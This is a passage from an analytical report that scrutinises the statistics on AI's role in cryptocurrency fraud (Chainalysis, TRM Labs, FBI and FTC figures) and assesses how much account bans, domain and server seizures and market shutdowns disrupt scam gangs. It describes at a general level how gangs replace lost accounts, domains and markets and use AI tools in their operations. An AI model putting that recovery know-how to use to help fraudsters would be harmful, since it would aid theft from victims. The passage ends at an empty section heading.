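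Koven's other figures support the same conclusion. She reports that scams using phishing kits were 688 times as effective "in dollar terms" as regular scams, and that scams buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. A kit such as Lighthouse costs from $88 a week. If buying one could multiply a gang's income by anything like 688, most gangs would soon buy one, and few regular scams would remain for comparison.

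The figure of 688 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the testimony. If the regular scams averaged $719,000, as those without an AI link did, the average kit buyer would have taken about $495 million. Either the regular scams in that comparison were much smaller, or a few very large wallets raise the kit buyers' average. Some of those wallets may belong to suppliers or launderers who serve many gangs. Lighthouse's customers mainly steal card details, so it isn't clear that the cryptocurrency they receive comes from victims.

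By this method, AI vendors have a much weaker association with revenue than kits or bulk accounts do. The ratios, including the one for AI, depend heavily on who the customers are, so they don't show that a batch of Facebook profiles is worth 50 times as much to a scammer as a face-swapping program.

Gangs that use AI without a visible payment have the opposite effect on the result. If AI tripled an operation's revenue from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and half of the operations without a link used AI they had paid for by card, operations without a link would average $1 million, and Chainalysis would measure a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3. Koven acknowledges that many scams buy AI through ordinary payment channels. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said that ChatGPT was part of daily operations, so most scams without a link may use AI.

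Differences in operation size make the effect of AI look too large, while hidden use makes it look too small. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out, so the 4.5 figure can't be treated as an upper or lower limit on what AI adds. If most scams without a link to a vendor do use ChatGPT, the comparison would mainly measure the effect of what Telegram vendors sell on top of language models, such as live face-swapping, rather than the effect of the models themselves.

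### More payments or larger ones

Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers suggests that the revenue gap comes mostly from the number of transfers. Scams with a link took about $138 per transfer ($4,838 divided by 35.1) and the others took about $133 ($518 divided by 3.89), but the linked scams received about nine times as many transfers.

Neither $138 nor $133 is a true average payment, because each comes from dividing median revenue by the average number of transfers. A few scams with very many transfers can raise that average without changing median revenue, which would make the typical payment look smaller than it was. If this affected the two groups differently, the similarity between the two figures could be a coincidence. Chainalysis could resolve this by publishing the median payment in each group.

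The other purchases show a similar pattern without this problem, because Koven directly reports the difference in their average transaction size. If "in dollar terms" refers to total revenue, dividing the difference in dollars by the difference in size gives the implied difference in the number of transactions.

| What the scam bought | Difference in revenue | Difference in transaction size | Implied difference in number of transactions |
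|---|---|---|---|
| Tools from AI vendors | 9.3-fold (median per day) | Almost none (rough) | 9-fold |
| Bulk social media accounts | 238-fold | 2-fold | 119-fold |
| Phishing kits | 688-fold | 4-fold | 172-fold |

In each row, the number of payments accounts for most of the difference. One would expect this if the buyers were simply bigger. It also fits Koven's first explanation, that AI lets the same staff handle more victims. It gives little support to her second, that AI makes scams more persuasive, at least if persuasion means getting victims to send larger sums at a time.

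Persuasion can also increase the number of payments. An operation receives more transfers if it contacts more people, if a larger share of them pay, or if each victim pays more often. A.H., the woman in the Ohio case, paid two fees after her first investment, and each would appear as another transfer. An extra fee paid because of a face-swapped call would therefore look like extra volume on the ledger. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would have to group transfers by victim, which is difficult when many victims pay from an exchange's pooled wallet.

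A typical payment of around $135 is also far below the romance-baiting losses in court cases. Either small payments, such as deposits on fake job platforms, dominate the data, or mixing medians and averages has lowered the figure. Either way, the comparison may not describe the operations that take people's pensions.

### A fairer comparison

Chainalysis already has the dates it needs for a better test. It could compare each operation's daily revenue in the months before its first payment to an AI vendor with its daily revenue in the months after. This would remove the effect of fixed differences between operations, such as the skill of their managers.

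Comparing a gang's revenue before and after it buys AI would not separate the effect of the AI from other growth. A gang may buy AI because business is good and it is about to hire more people, in which case its revenue would have risen anyway. The test therefore also needs operations of the same size, growing at the same speed, that had not yet bought anything. In an invented example, a gang earns $3,000 a day before it buys a face-swapping program and $4,500 afterwards, while similar gangs that did not buy one go from $3,000 to $4,000 over the same months. The program would then account for $500 a day, or 12.5% more than the $4,000 the gang could have expected without it. Comparing the same gang with the median scam that has no link to an AI vendor would instead suggest that buyers earn almost nine times as much.

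The company would also have to finalize its list of addresses before looking at the results. If it investigates a gang more closely after spotting an AI purchase, it will find more of the gang's addresses from that period, and the gang's revenue will appear to jump when it made the purchase.

A sudden interruption in supply would be even more informative, because the gangs would not have chosen its timing. If police shut down one popular face-swapping vendor, investigators could check whether its customers' revenue fell more than that of similar gangs. Telegram's ban on Huione Guarantee's channels in May 2025 is a poor substitute because it hit launderers, data sellers and AI vendors together.

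Koven reports that, in a Chainalysis analysis, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday since about 2022, after adjustment for trends and seasons. She treats the drop as evidence that people in East and Southeast Asia play an important part in the scams. The same analysis could also help test whether the scams are being automated. If models were replacing workers, the holiday drop should shrink each year, because software can keep running through the holiday. It might not disappear even then, because the senior staff who close deals and the launderers who move the money would still take the week off.

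### TRM's index

TRM Labs published its AI-in-Crime Adoption Index in August 2026. It covers four types of cryptocurrency crime: scams, hacking, ransomware and drug sales. Each type gets a score from 0 to 100 on three components:

- Prevalence is the share of known activity that involves AI.
- Lifecycle breadth is the number of stages with evidence of AI use, out of targeting, deception, execution, laundering and cash-out.
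- Sophistication runs from basic generated text and images, through deepfakes, to autonomous systems.

TRM Labs combines the components into a "weighted composite", but its description of the method doesn't give the weights or explain how the four types of crime are combined into one number. The overall score was 54 in 2026, up from about 28 in 2024. Scams scored highest and were the only type to reach the top stage, which TRM calls Mature.

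The missing weights matter because they can change a crime type's total score. For example, a crime type might score 10 for prevalence, 80 for breadth and 70 for sophistication because a few criminals use advanced AI at almost every stage. With equal weights, its total would be 53. If prevalence counted for 60% and the other two components for 20% each, the total would be 36. A reader who sees only the total can't tell whether many criminals use AI or a few use advanced AI at many stages.

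The rise since 2024 also depends partly on how much people have written about AI and crime. TRM scores each year separately and counts a capability only if a dated source shows that it existed by then, which prevents the company from attributing today's tools to earlier years. But researchers, police forces and AI companies have published far more on the subject since 2024, and each newly documented stage can raise the breadth score even if criminals were already doing the same thing.

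TRM also reports that criminal adoption of AI rose 40% year on year, a figure that The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) repeats. This is close to the 39% average yearly growth needed for the index to rise from 28 to 54 in two years. The index also rises when the same gangs use AI at more stages or in more advanced ways, so its near doubling doesn't mean that twice as many gangs use AI. According to TRM, the steepest gains were in scams and hacking.

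TRM appears to have changed what its stage names mean. In July 2025 Redbord told Congress that "AI dominates criminal activity" in the Mature phase, and that no type of crime had fully reached that phase. He placed most AI-enabled fraud in the Emerging phase, where people use AI tools alongside their own work. The 2026 index defines Mature as "embedded and scaled". A compound whose workers paste ChatGPT's replies into WhatsApp would be Emerging by the 2025 definition and could be Mature by the 2026 one, even if it worked the same way in both years.

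Redbord's view of AI seems to have shifted too. In the same testimony, he said AI was creating entirely new categories of criminal threat. In August 2026 he told The Block: "AI has not invented new crimes. It removed the constraints on old ones." The later view fits the evidence from inside the compounds much better.

### Counting reports that mention AI

The most concrete numbers behind the index come from scam reports. References to AI in these reports rose about 25-fold from 2022 to 2025, but TRM Labs does not attribute the whole increase to criminal use of AI. Many victims mention AI because they asked ChatGPT whether they had been scammed. Reports in which AI was part of the scam rose about 13-fold.

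TRM says that scammers' use accounts for about half of the increase. That is true only if nearly all the mentions in 2022 were about scammers. If there were 100 mentions in 2022, all about scammers, there would be 2,500 by 2025, including 1,300 about scammers, and scammers' use would account for half of the increase. If only 60 of the first 100 were about scammers, the same growth rate would give 780 by 2025, and scammers' use would account for less than a third of the increase. TRM's assumption is reasonable because victims could not have consulted ChatGPT before its release.

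TRM does not publish the share of reported scams in which AI played a part, either for 2022 or for now, so the 13-fold rise could be from 0.1% to 1.3% or from 2% to 26%. It is also inconsistent about what grew, sometimes describing the rise as growth in the share of reports that involve AI and sometimes as growth in the number. If it means the number, some of the rise may come from more people using the reporting site.

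TRM calls the result a conservative floor because many victims never notice that AI was used. But the count also includes fake AI trading bots, so the 13-fold figure could be too high or too low as a measure of how scammers' methods have changed.

TRM's most dramatic figure is a roughly 400-fold rise in reported losses to AI scams from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. The company warns that this rests on a very small base and "a single outsized report", and calls it directional. In an invented example, four victims report losing $50,000 in total in the first quarter. In the second quarter, four others report the same total and a fifth reports losing $20 million. Reported losses rise 401-fold, entirely because of the fifth report.

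TRM attaches no such warning to its claim that reported losses from deepfake scams in 2026 had already exceeded those for all of 2025 by 263%, and it gives no dollar amounts for either year. If the outsized report involved a deepfake, it could account for much of this increase too.

### The origin of the 500% claim

The figure most often linked to TRM Labs is a rise of about 500% in AI-enabled scams in a year. It appears in the *2026 Crypto Crime Report*, published in January, which gives no source, count or definition for it. TRM Labs' *How AI is Changing the Scale and Speed of Crypto Fraud*, last updated in April 2026, repeats the figure as something TRM "observed" and treats it as a measure of how fast fraudsters are adopting AI. It doesn't explain how the rise was measured either.

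The most likely source of the 500% figure is a count of complaints. In 2025 TRM Labs reported that Chainabuse had received 456% more reports of scams involving generative AI between May 2024 and April 2025 than in the previous twelve months, when reports had risen 78%. Redbord gave Congress the same figures that July. TRM does not connect them to the 500% figure, which may come from a later count on the same site or from something else.

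The simplest explanation for the 456% and 500% figures is that both describe the same jump in reports, measured over overlapping periods. The 500% rise is unlikely to have come on top of the 456% rise. A 456% rise multiplies the number of reports by 5.6 and a 500% rise multiplies it by six, so together they would produce a 33-fold increase. TRM later reported only a 13-fold rise for 2022 to 2025, though the series may not be identical.

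If so, the 500% mostly reflects a kind of fraud that doesn't require a compound or weeks of chat. Among AI scams, Chainabuse users most often reported deepfake giveaways, in which a fake video shows someone like Elon Musk promising to double any cryptocurrency that viewers send. Before deepfakes, thieves ran the same scheme with real interviews. In one case from June 2024, an address received money from several apparent victims within about 20 minutes, probably while the video was streaming.

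If AI-enabled fraud was already common, a sixfold rise in it should also have noticeably increased total cryptocurrency fraud. TRM's estimate of all the money sent to such fraud was slightly lower for 2025 than for 2024, though the company expects to revise the 2025 figure upwards. Either AI-enabled scams started from a very small base, or existing scams adopted AI without bringing in much more money overall.

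By August 2026 TRM Labs had become more careful. Its index does not repeat the 500% figure, and the company says it relies on report counts "rather than a single headline percentage". It adds that growth in dollars is harder to attribute to AI because the largest scams by value are not advertised as AI.

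## What FBI, FTC and industry loss totals show

If AI has made cryptocurrency fraud much more productive, victims' losses should have grown faster as gangs adopted it. Losses reported to American authorities have grown, but they were already growing quickly before ChatGPT existed, and one of the two main tracing companies estimates that fraud was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024. These totals also count different things, which often explains the gaps between them.

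### Who counts what

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints that victims file online. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 181,565 involved cryptocurrency, with losses of $11.366 billion. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for $7.2 billion of the cryptocurrency losses, from 61,559 complaints.

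The FBI applies its cryptocurrency label to any complaint that contains "some reference to virtual currency", whatever the type of crime. The $11.4 billion therefore also includes $1.2 billion from fake technical support and $939 million from personal data breaches. Each complaint has only one crime type, so a romance-baiting victim who lost money on a fake trading platform could appear under either investment or romance fraud.

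The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects reports of all kinds of consumer fraud, online and offline. Chainalysis and TRM Labs instead rely mostly on blockchain data, adding up payments to addresses they have linked to scams worldwide.

| Source | What it counts | 2025 total | Does the total show AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Losses in complaints that mention cryptocurrency | $11.4 billion | Only if the complaint mentions AI |
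| FTC | Losses in reports of all consumer fraud | $15.9 billion | No |
| Chainalysis | Payments to known scam addresses | At least $14 billion | No |
| TRM Labs | Payments to verified scam addresses and to addresses that victims reported | $35 billion | No |

### The FBI's first AI count

The FBI published its first count of complaints involving AI for 2025. It received 22,364, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. The count covers every kind of internet crime, but investment fraud accounts for most of the losses.

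| Crime type | Complaints that mention AI | Losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
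| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All other listed types | 4,146 | $63.5 million | – |
| Missing from the breakdown | 8,868 | $94.8 million | – |

The FBI does not explain why its breakdown leaves out 40% of the AI complaints. Its table for all internet crime has a similar gap of about 240,000 complaints, so the FBI probably doesn't assign a type to every complaint.

The FBI reports losses that involve both AI and cryptocurrency as $659 million in its AI tables and $742 million in its cryptocurrency tables. The smaller figure probably covers only complaints with a crime type, since it is 89% of the larger one and the breakdown by crime type includes the same share of AI losses. That would make $742 million the better figure. On that basis, losses that involve both account for 6.5% of all cryptocurrency losses and 83% of all AI losses.

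Victims of investment fraud who mentioned AI lost about $145,000 on average, compared with $119,000 for all victims of investment fraud. AI may have made those scams more persuasive, but people who lose more also have more reason to investigate and to write a detailed complaint, which makes them more likely to mention AI.

### What a mention of AI means

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* concludes that the count almost certainly misses much of the AI involved. Victims have little chance of noticing the AI. Someone who receives a fluent message can't tell whether the sender speaks good English or pasted the text from ChatGPT, and a successful face swap looks like an ordinary video call. Victims also never see the schedules, debt records and translated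 instructions that AI produces inside a scam compound.

The FBI makes a weaker argument for the same conclusion. It compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the total of more than $8 billion and says the gap shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would be the same if AI had played no part in the other cases. The interviews with compound workers are much better evidence that victims fail to notice AI.

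The label can also overcount AI use, as TRM's reports do, when victims mention AI only because the scam advertised an AI trading bot or because they asked ChatGPT about the scam. If the FBI's complaints resemble TRM's reports, scammers used AI in only about half of the cases the FBI labelled. That estimate leaves out cases in which the victim never noticed the AI.

The undercount is probably the larger error, because ChatGPT use had become routine in the compounds. Correcting it would show how much money victims lost to gangs that use AI, but not how much of that loss was due to AI, since a gang that translates its messages with ChatGPT might have stolen most of the same money with Google Translate.

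### The FTC's broader total

Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $12.5 billion in 2024, according to AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that investment scams accounted for about half of the 2025 losses, or roughly $8 billion. That is about 40% more than the $5.7 billion the FTC reported for investment scams in 2024. The FTC breaks its data down by fraud type, payment method and contact method, none of which shows whether the fraudster used AI.

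Bank payments accounted for the largest losses in 2025, followed by cryptocurrency, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. AARP puts their combined losses at over $4 billion. If the total is close to $4 billion, cryptocurrency losses were at most about $2 billion, less than a fifth of the FBI's figure.

Much of that difference may come from how the agencies classify a loss. Many victims buy cryptocurrency at an exchange with money from their bank, and they may report the payment method to the FTC as "bank transfer." The FBI applies its cryptocurrency label to any complaint that mentions cryptocurrency. Many people also seem to leave out the payment method. Credit cards and payment apps, the most common methods, add only $737 million to the $4 billion, which leaves most of the $15.9 billion unexplained.

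Adding the FBI's $8.6 billion in investment losses to the FTC's $8 billion would count some victims twice. The FTC's database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so the same loss can appear in both totals.

The FTC received about as many fraud reports in 2024 as in 2023, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. This could be a sign that scams have become more persuasive, and AI-written messages might have contributed. However, because the figure covers only people who file reports, it would also rise if fewer people reported scams they had spotted in time.

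Fraudsters' use of social media to find victims may also explain much of the growth in losses, whether or not they use AI to write to them. Total fraud losses were about five times higher in 2025 than in 2020, while losses to scams on social media were eight times higher, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

### Losses that nobody reports

TRM Labs lists several reasons why victims don't report fraud, including embarrassment, fear for their reputation, doubt that they can recover the money and not knowing where to report it. Some don't yet know that they are victims because they still believe the balance shown on a fake trading platform. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them were unaware of the scam.

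Estimates of the true total usually multiply the reported losses. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, cites research suggesting that 85% of fraud victims never report the crime. He takes $16.6 billion as the FBI's figure for cryptocurrency scams in 2024, divides it by the remaining 15% and gets $110 billion.

The $16.6 billion figure, often mistaken for cryptocurrency losses, was the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2024, including hacking, extortion and fraud paid by bank transfer. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) gives the cryptocurrency figure for 2024 as $9.2 billion, and the FBI's reported growth rate of 22% implies about $9.3 billion. With the cryptocurrency figure, Marrinan's method would produce about $62 billion instead of $110 billion.

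Because of this error, he also puts the FBI's figure 67% above Chainalysis's estimate for 2024. The correct FBI figure is about 6% below the $9.9 billion that Chainalysis first published, and further below its later revision.

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, makes a similar estimate for 2025. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the federation's figures as $148.2 billion for all online crime, $80.7 billion for cryptocurrency and $6.3 billion for fraud that used AI. Each is about 7.1 times the FBI's figure, so AI's share is the same as in the FBI's data, about 4%, and the estimate adds no information about how much fraud involves AI.

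Multiplying in this way also assumes that people who don't report lose as much on average as those who do. They probably lose less, because someone who has lost $500 has less reason to file a complaint than someone who has lost a pension. If AI makes it worthwhile to pursue poorer targets, many of the new losses will be small losses, which complaint data are most likely to miss.

### Why the industry totals differ

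Chainalysis's $14 billion and $17 billion are the same estimate at different stages. The company had traced at least $14 billion in payments for 2025 when it published in January 2026, according to its chapter on scams, republished by Asia Times. Its annual estimates grow by an average of 24% between one report and the next, which would bring the total to about $17 billion. Koven then gave the Senate the $17 billion as an estimate for 2025, although it includes about $3 billion in payments that the company had not yet found.

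TRM's $35 billion includes $12 billion paid to addresses that victims and other members of the public had reported. Its verified total is $23 billion, still $6 billion more than Chainalysis's projection. The companies have different lists of addresses and may define fraud differently. Pyramid and Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money, account for about $6.1 billion of TRM's total. Chainalysis also counts high-yield investment schemes, many of which work this way, but nobody can tell how closely the two categories match without Chainalysis's list.

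Tracing companies can miss many addresses even when the ones they identify are correct. Marrinan describes an academic test of Chainalysis's data on a bitcoin mixer and two drug markets. Chainalysis had identified 25%, 79% and 95% of their addresses, and at most 0.15% of its identifications were wrong. None of the three was a scam, so these rates can't be used to correct the $14 billion, but they show that even a careful total can be far too low.

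The FBI's figures also suggest that Chainalysis's worldwide figure of $14 billion is too low. The FBI's $11.4 billion comes mostly from Americans, since people abroad reported only about $1.6 billion of the losses to all internet crime. If both figures were complete and measured the same thing, Americans would account for most of the world's cryptocurrency scam losses. That is unlikely, because scammers also target people across Europe, Asia and Africa. The FBI's total includes extortion and data theft, which partly explains the high American share, but investment fraud alone comes to $7.2 billion, about half of Chainalysis's figure.

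### Losses before and after ChatGPT

The FBI's longest series, which covers all internet crime, shows no obvious acceleration in losses when generative AI became widely available. Losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022 and $20.9 billion in 2025. That is an increase of about $3 billion a year before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and $3.5 billion a year afterwards, but the percentage growth was much faster before. The pandemic pushed more of life online, which may have raised the earlier rate.

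Most of the more specific measures also rose in 2025, though by very different amounts.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, all internet crime | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| FBI, cryptocurrency | About $9.3 billion | $11.4 billion | +22% |
| FTC, all consumer fraud | $12.5 billion | $15.9 billion | +27% |
| Chainalysis, first estimate for each year | $9.9 billion | $14 billion | +41% |
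| Chainalysis, with 2024 revised | $12 billion | $14 billion | +17% |
| TRM Labs | $38 billion | $35 billion | −8% |

The two Chainalysis rows show how much revisions matter. The company had an extra year to find addresses for the revised 2024 figure, so comparing that figure with the first estimate for 2025 understates the growth. Comparing the first estimates for both years is fairer, provided the company was equally good at finding addresses each time.

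The fall in TRM's total has the same weakness. It would disappear if TRM found just 9% more fraud for 2025, and the company warns against interpreting it as a real decline. Marrinan's comparison implies that TRM has already raised its 2024 total from about $10.7 billion to $38 billion, though some of the increase may come from a change in what the company counts.

AI use grew quickly over the same period. TRM's AI index nearly doubled from 2024 to 2026, and by 2025 every operation the interviewed insiders described was using ChatGPT daily. The 22% rise in cryptocurrency losses reported to the FBI is consistent with a modest gain from AI across many gangs. However, reported losses not labeled as cryptocurrency grew by about 31%. AI could have helped those frauds too, but so could anything else that affects online crime generally.

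The figures also differ on where the growth came from. Complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose 48% while losses rose 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. That would make sense if AI helped gangs reach more people, including poorer ones. Chainalysis, by contrast, found that the average payment rose from $782 to $2,764. If that average covers all the payments in its totals, the number of payments fell from about 15 million to 5 million. That would make sense if AI persuaded victims to send larger sums, but not if it mainly helped gangs reach more victims. The two sources cover different populations, and one victim can make many payments, so they could both be right.

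People aged 60 and over accounted for about three quarters of the increase in cryptocurrency losses reported to the FBI. Their losses rose from $2.84 billion to $4.35 billion, while losses for everyone else, including people who gave no age, rose by only about 8%. Gangs may have used AI to target retirees more effectively, or they may have concentrated on people with savings. More victims in this age group may also have reported their losses or stated their age.

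### Prices, enforcement and a few giant schemes

Rising cryptocurrency prices can increase the dollar value of a fraud even if victims send the same number of coins. Price changes probably had little direct effect in 2025, because stablecoins made up about 84% of the money TRM traced to verified frauds, up from 70% in 2024. With that 2025 mix, a 50% rise in the price of every other coin would increase the total by only about 8%. Prices may have a larger indirect effect, since a rising market makes a fake investment look more plausible and gives existing holders more to lose.

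Enforcement can increase the measured total even as it reduces fraud, because court cases and sanctions reveal new addresses that tracing companies then add to their totals. The total may therefore be higher in a year with many investigations than in a year with few, even if gangs stole less.

Police warnings can also increase the number of complaints. The FBI notified 3,780 people in 2025, while cryptocurrency investment complaints rose by about 20,000. Even if everyone notified had then filed a first complaint, they would account for less than a fifth of the increase. Wider publicity could have had a larger effect, but the complaint figures don't show how much of the increase came from greater awareness rather than more fraud.

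A few large schemes can also change the yearly totals. TRM counted 13 pyramid and Ponzi schemes that each took more than $100 million in 2025, compared with six in 2024, and the category grew by about $2 billion. One of them, Treasure NFT, took about $800 million and spread widely in India and Pakistan. Fraud on this scale existed before generative AI. Asia Times describes a Chinese investment fraud that deceived more than 128,000 people between 2014 and 2017.

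Headlines have nevertheless attributed the whole increase to AI. The 17% in PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* (2026) is the growth in all scams, measured against the revised 2024 figure. The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributes a 1,400% rise in cases and the full $14 billion to scammers' use of AI tools. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that such entries do not represent its official views.

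Chainalysis's 1,400% figure is for growth in impersonation scams, whether or not they used AI. One of its main examples is a group that allegedly stole nearly $16 million by posing as Coinbase support staff. According to Asia Times, the group got customers' details through a bribery scheme in which a former Coinbase agent allegedly accepted $250,000. Knowing those details would make a caller convincing without a deepfake.

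The average payment to impersonation scams rose by more than 600%, or about sevenfold, while their total rose about fifteenfold. The number of payments roughly doubled, so most of the growth came from larger payments. A few big thefts, or one newly identified group of addresses, could have produced much of that increase.

Cryptocurrency losses rose by about $2 billion in 2025, and losses in FBI complaints that mentioned both AI and cryptocurrency totaled $742 million. Even if AI had caused all of those losses and there had been none the year before, they would account for only 36% of the increase. AI's true contribution could be larger, because victims often fail to notice it, or much smaller, because many of them would have lost the money without it.

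## What bans, seizures and blocklists achieve

Cryptocurrency losses reported to the FBI rose by 22% in 2025, even though companies and police closed many accounts, websites and markets used by fraudsters that year. Losses might have risen more without these closures and seizures. But gangs can replace much of what they lose cheaply, and AI lowers the cost of some replacements further. The main exception is stolen money, which a gang has to replace by finding new victims.

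| Point of attack | Who can act | What the gang loses | How it recovers | Does AI make recovery cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accounts | AI companies | Help with translation, drafting and images | Opens new accounts or changes models | Yes, because nobody can ban a gang from a model on its own server |
| Messaging and social media accounts | Platforms such as Meta and Telegram | Contact with targets | Buys more accounts | A little: AI can write profiles but not supply phone numbers |
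| Domains | Registrars, courts, blocklist operators | Visitors | Points a spare domain at the same server | Hardly, because kits already make this easy |
| Servers | Hosting companies, police | Site software and victims' records | Restores a backup elsewhere | Partly: AI can rewrite software but not lost records |
| Criminal markets | Telegram, police, sanctions authorities | Suppliers and escrow | Follows the sellers to another market | No |
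| Cryptocurrency | Exchanges, stablecoin issuers, courts | The money | Steals again | Only by helping to open new accounts |

### Banned accounts

OpenAI's investigation of the scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, began with a lead from WhatsApp. Each company can see a different part of a scam, such as a worker asking OpenAI's model for a translated love letter or a WhatsApp account contacting hundreds of strangers. OpenAI banned the network's accounts, shared signals with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the same people to return. OpenAI does not report whether the scams stopped.

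The ban probably did little to disrupt the network. Workers in the KK Park compound used free ChatGPT accounts, and most of the insiders who were asked about AI described being told to hide their location. KT Smart Translation, a program that scam workers use, relies on three outside services besides ChatGPT. The information in banned accounts may be more useful than the ban, because it can help WhatsApp find more scam accounts and help the police find the people running them.

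Social media accounts cost more to replace. In one New York case, Russian-language Facebook advertisements led people to fake trading platforms. Finance Magnates' *New York Disrupts Cross-Border Crypto Scam as Meta Shuts 700 Accounts* reports that Meta shut down more than 700 accounts linked to the advertisements after the authorities alerted it. The authorities also took down over 100 websites and froze or seized $440,000, according to FinanceFeeds' *New York Authorities Disrupt Crypto Scam Targeting Russian-Speaking Residents*.

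If each account cost the $70 to $100 that compounds pay for a social media identity, replacing all 700 would cost $49,000 to $70,000. That is less than the average loss of $117,000 among people who complained to the FBI about fake cryptocurrency investments in 2025.

A ban may hurt a gang more by cutting off victims who were about to pay than by removing the account itself. AI can help the gang win those victims back. One Cambodian network, for example, used ChatGPT to explain away WhatsApp's bans.

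### Domains, blocklists and servers

Reporting a site does not always speed up its removal. *INFERMAL* (2025) compared 768 phishing domains that researchers reported to 22 registrars with domains they did not report. The reported domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes and the others for 61. The researchers suggest that the registrars may already have subscribed to lists of malicious domains, or that other people were reporting the same domains. If so, the experiment shows only that one more complaint adds little when a registrar already knows about a site.

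Registrars are less likely to know about scams that contain no malicious code. *Anansi* checked 135 job-scam sites against four lists. VirusTotal flagged 29.6% of them, Google Safe Browsing 15.6% and MetaMask's blocklist 7.8%, while PhishFort's flagged none. Two of these rates are several times higher than those Muzammil and colleagues found for fake investment sites, but most job-scam sites would still have opened without a warning.

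Warnings also spread slowly from one list to another. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* found that most of the other phishing blocklists it studied were a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days behind the list kept by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. The Smishing Triad stopped using 29% of its domains within two days. For fake trading platforms, which often stay up for months, a delay of a few days matters much less than never being listed.

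Brooklyn prosecutors disrupted about 400 domains used for cryptocurrency investment fraud over two years, but new ones soon appeared, as Greig (2026) reports in *Brooklyn DA's office disrupts crypto scam targeting Russian community*. So in October 2026 they and the FBI also targeted the servers behind the sites, seizing or disrupting 241 domains and 112 servers used by a gang with infrastructure in Ukraine and other Eastern European countries.

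The authorities recovered about $300,000 in a three-year investigation. Prosecutors say the gang stole "many millions" from Russian-speaking victims. If the gang stole $10 million, the authorities recovered 3% of it.

The 241 domains were a small share of investment scam sites. Crimson, the detection system that Muzammil and colleagues built, found 189 new ones a day in 2024, so criminals worldwide could replace the 241 in little more than a day. The servers were probably a bigger loss to the gang, because they held its software and victim records. Data on the servers also showed that the gang contacted victims again weeks later and offered to recover their money for a fee. Without a backup, the gang would lose the list of victims it needed for this second fraud.

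Nobody has yet measured how quickly this gang recovered, but another crime provides good evidence. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) followed two waves of police seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites, which rent out attacks that knock other websites offline. Many of the seized sites came back quickly, some within hours. Operators were faster after the second wave, apparently because they had prepared for it. Of 25 replacement domains, 19 closely resembled the old ones, which would have helped customers find them. A fake trading platform does not need a similar name, because the scammer can send the victim a new link.

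### Where the sellers went after Huione

Huione Guarantee, the largest criminal market on Telegram, had a fallback before it closed. In December 2024, five months before Telegram banned its channels, Huione bought a 30% stake in a smaller market, Tudou Guarantee, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). The ban followed a US move to cut Huione's parent company off from the American financial system. According to Crypto News Australia's *Dark Markets Shift to Tudou After $27B Huione Shutdown, Elliptic Finds*, Huione then encouraged its merchants to move to Tudou, which took over its users and trading volume almost immediately.

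Telegram banned the channels of another market, Xinbi Guarantee, in the same month. Xinbi opened new ones, and Telegram let them stay. Robinson writes in his RUSI commentary that Telegram had decided to stop banning such markets, on the grounds that they helped Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad. Xinbi grew to more than half a million users and handled $35 million a day.

Pressure on owners and payment companies had more lasting effects. Tudou closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. Huione Pay, the group's payment company, kept processing large sums after the Telegram ban, but a rush of withdrawals later forced it to freeze customers' money. Cambodia's central bank then revoked its licence, according to ICIJ's *Cambodian payment processor freezes customer funds before regulators shut it down*. But Robinson told The Hacker News in January 2026 that about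 as many markets were still operating as before.

In September 2026 the US government targeted Xinbi's Telegram channels and its money at the same time. A court authorised the seizure of the channels, the Treasury imposed sanctions, and Tether froze $52.8 million in 52 wallets. The frozen money equalled about a day and a half of Xinbi's turnover, although Reddick reports that $12 million of it was in two wallets that collected payments from vendors. Xinbi told its users it would switch from USDT to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Robinson expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make this very difficult.

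AI does little to help a market recover, because a market depends on deposits and on customers who trust it to hold their money. Closing a market can still interrupt the supply of AI tools. Chainalysis research cited by The Hacker News found that sellers of scam technology received at least $375.9 million in 2024. Payments to AI vendors grew by 1,900% a year from 2021 to 2024. That is an 8,000-fold rise over three years, so AI vendors must have received almost nothing in 2021.

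### How much money freezes catch

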